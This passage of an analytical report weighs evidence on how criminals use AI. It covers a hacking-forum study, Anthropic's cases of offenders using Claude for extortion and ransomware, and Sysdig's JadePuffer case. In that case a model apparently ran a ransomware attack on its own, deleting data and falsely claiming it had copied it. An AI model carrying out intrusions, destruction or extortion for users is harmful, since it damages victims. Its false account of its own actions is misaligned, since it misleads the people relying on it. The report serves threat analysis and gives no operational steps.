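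Another limit is that many people join hacking forums as much for company and status as for instruction, and chatbots don't offer the first two. Forum members complained about AI-written posts because they had come to talk to people.

Offenders did adopt AI where they were already mass-producing content for small returns. They used it to fill spam websites that earn advertising money, run social media bots, write e-books and talk to the targets of romance scams. Some of these schemes earned a few hundred dollars a week. Saturation was already visible. Google's AI summaries were taking visitors away from the spam sites, and romance scammers reported that people had become warier or were talking to chatbots instead. Some thought a real person could now charge more.

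Hughes and colleagues therefore worry most about threats outside traditional hacking. They consider AI-made sexual images used for harassment a more urgent problem, and found a seller offering them for $1 each in 2023. They also suggest that AI's biggest effect on cybercrime could be to push programmers out of legitimate work and into crime. They advise governments and industry not to panic.

### What forum posts can and can't show

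The study is strong evidence about open forums, where beginners are most likely to look for help. It is much weaker evidence about invite-only groups and established gangs, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. For example, scam operations that can afford to pay AI vendors may never discuss doing so on a public forum.

Much of the argument relies on things the researchers didn't find. They reason that if AI agents were making criminals money, someone on the forums would be selling agents or guides to using them. That is plausible, since these communities have long sold tools and tutorials, but people with a profitable method also have a reason to keep it secret.

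A fall in the number of posts about a use of AI isn't enough to tell whether it succeeded or failed. Discussion of AI-written articles fell steadily after an early peak, and Hughes and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the method worked and no longer needed much discussion. Discussion of criminal chatbots also fell, but they interpret that as a sign of disappointment. User reports support the distinction, because users had reported successes with articles and hardly any with the chatbots.

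The keyword search finds only threads that mention AI, so it would also miss a seller who used a model to write malware and didn't say so. Hughes and colleagues expect sellers to advertise their use of AI because it attracts attention, but a buyer of ransomware may not care whether a model wrote it.

They also tried sorting the threads with GPT-OSS-20b, the smallest model in AISLE's tests. About 80% of the threads it marked as relevant to AI-assisted coding were relevant, but it almost always put them in the wrong category. This cheap model could narrow the search, but people still had to read the results.

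### Criminals who used Claude

AI companies can see activity that never appears on forums. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) and its September 2026 successor describe offenders the company caught using Claude. The table lists the cases with the clearest financial motive.

| Case | Model | Money | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations, 2025 | Claude, through Claude Code | Demands of $75,000 to $500,000 or more; payments unknown | Set the goals and gave Claude standing instructions on methods |
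| Ransomware seller in the UK, 2025 | Claude | Asked $400 to $1,200 per package; sales unknown | Directed the development, advertised and sold |
| North Korean remote workers, 2025 | Claude | Salaries; amount due to AI unknown | Applied for jobs and held them under false identities |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | Extortion payments unknown; one claimed $7,000 in legitimate rewards | Chose targets and reviewed stolen data |
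| Thief of hotel-booking and financial data, 2026 | Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | Sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million; no payment reported | Set the scope of the attack on each target |

Most of these sums are demands or asking prices. If the 17 organisations had paid at the same 15% rate as Coveware's clients extorted over stolen data, the extortionist would have taken roughly $190,000 to $1.3 million. That is far more than a coding assistant costs, but nobody has published evidence that any of the organisations paid.

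In the North Korean case, the workers earned real income from their employers. Anthropic cites FBI assessments that such schemes earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That figure covers all of the schemes' income, and they existed before these models, so it doesn't measure what AI added. Anthropic reports that the workers it observed seemed unable to write code or professional emails without Claude. If so, the model replaced years of training, and a worker could perhaps hold several jobs at once.

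The ransomware seller seemed just as dependent on Claude, and had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025. This case doesn't fit well with the results of Hughes and colleagues, who found no serious malware for sale with AI built into it and only trivial products whose sellers said AI had helped write them. But a low price and a capable product don't show that anyone bought the ransomware.

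ShinyHunters is a loose criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. Its suspected affiliates used AI agents for nearly all the work in one operation, which reached data from about 200 customers of a software company. They also went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic says that the operators often didn't understand the systems they were attacking and left the details to the model. The only specific income in Anthropic's account is one attacker's claim to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two victims through their official reward programmes for reporting flaws.

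Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks. The cases are consistent with that, but the company chose the most notable ones it had found and had no comparison group of similar criminals working without AI. It also sees only its own customers, so an offender who used another company's model would not appear among the cases.

Other companies' reports are less detailed. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes an attacker who used AI to build a system for testing malware against security software. Sophos, the security company that found it, linked the activity to ransomware and data theft. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reports that a lone hacker used AI to complete in 72 hours an attack that would normally have taken weeks. These accounts suggest that AI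 saves attackers time, but neither reports how much money the attackers made.

### JadePuffer

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig described what it considers the first documented case of a language model running a ransomware operation from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker broke into a server used for building AI applications and from there attacked a company's production database. The model encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted other data and left a ransom note.

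Clark infers from the attacker's commands that a model was in control. Many of the more than 600 commands had comments explaining their purpose. After one failed login, the attacker issued a correct fix involving several steps within 31 seconds, faster than a person could plausibly have diagnosed the problem and written it. This is good evidence that a model wrote the commands and responded to errors by itself. It doesn't show who chose the victim or how much that person intervened. Sysdig doesn't know which model it was, what instructions it had or where it got the database password.

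Axios, citing Sysdig, reports that a single hacker automated most of the attack, including negotiations with the victim. Clark's report doesn't mention a lone hacker or any negotiation. ITPro notes that the victim's identity wasn't disclosed, which makes the story hard to check.

The operation was much better at causing damage than at making money. The model never saved the encryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records by paying. The model wrote that it had copied the data before deleting it, but Sysdig found no evidence of this. The attacker may not even control the payment address, which appears as an example in bitcoin's technical documentation. The address belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, so it may be the attacker's, but the model may also have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

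Clark writes that the skill needed to run ransomware has fallen to "whatever it costs to run an agent". That may be nearly true for breaking into a neglected server through old, well-known flaws. But a ransomware business also has to return the victim's data, or at least convince the victim that it will, and this operation could do neither. Although each attempt probably cost very little, the operation may have earned nothing even when an attack succeeded.

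Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports that JadePuffer later re-entered the same server with new ransomware aimed at about 180 file types, including trained AI models. If the attacker keeps the key this time, a company might pay more to recover an expensive model than it would for configuration records.

### Experienced criminals and newcomers

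The forum study and the incidents are more consistent than they seem. The forum data end in December 2025, while Anthropic's later cases run from that month to August 2026, when models had become much better at working alone. Hughes and colleagues allowed for a major change in 2026. The two sources also cover different people. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates already had ways to sell data and extort victims, so faster intrusions could bring in more money. JadePuffer's operator apparently had a capable agent but no working way to get paid, which is the kind of bottleneck Hughes and colleagues describe.

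The incidents give little evidence that criminals need the largest models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and the attackers it caught used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Safeguards on the top models may have kept criminals away, or the cheaper models may have been good enough. The reports don't specify which of the three did which work, so they don't show whether a small model like Haiku would have been enough.

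Criminals had also used open-weight models less than the low prices of these models might suggest. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models take more expertise and computing power to run. That reason will weaken as the gap between open and closed models narrows and more companies rent out open models.

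A market in ready-made attack agents would be a clearer sign of the "crime gang in a box". ZeroFox had not seen any for sale by July 2026, and thought the agents were still too unreliable to produce workable extortion demands. But the lack of a market is weaker evidence than it was for earlier criminal tools. Anthropic points out that free, public frameworks for security testing already do much of what these packages would do, so a criminal may not need to buy one.
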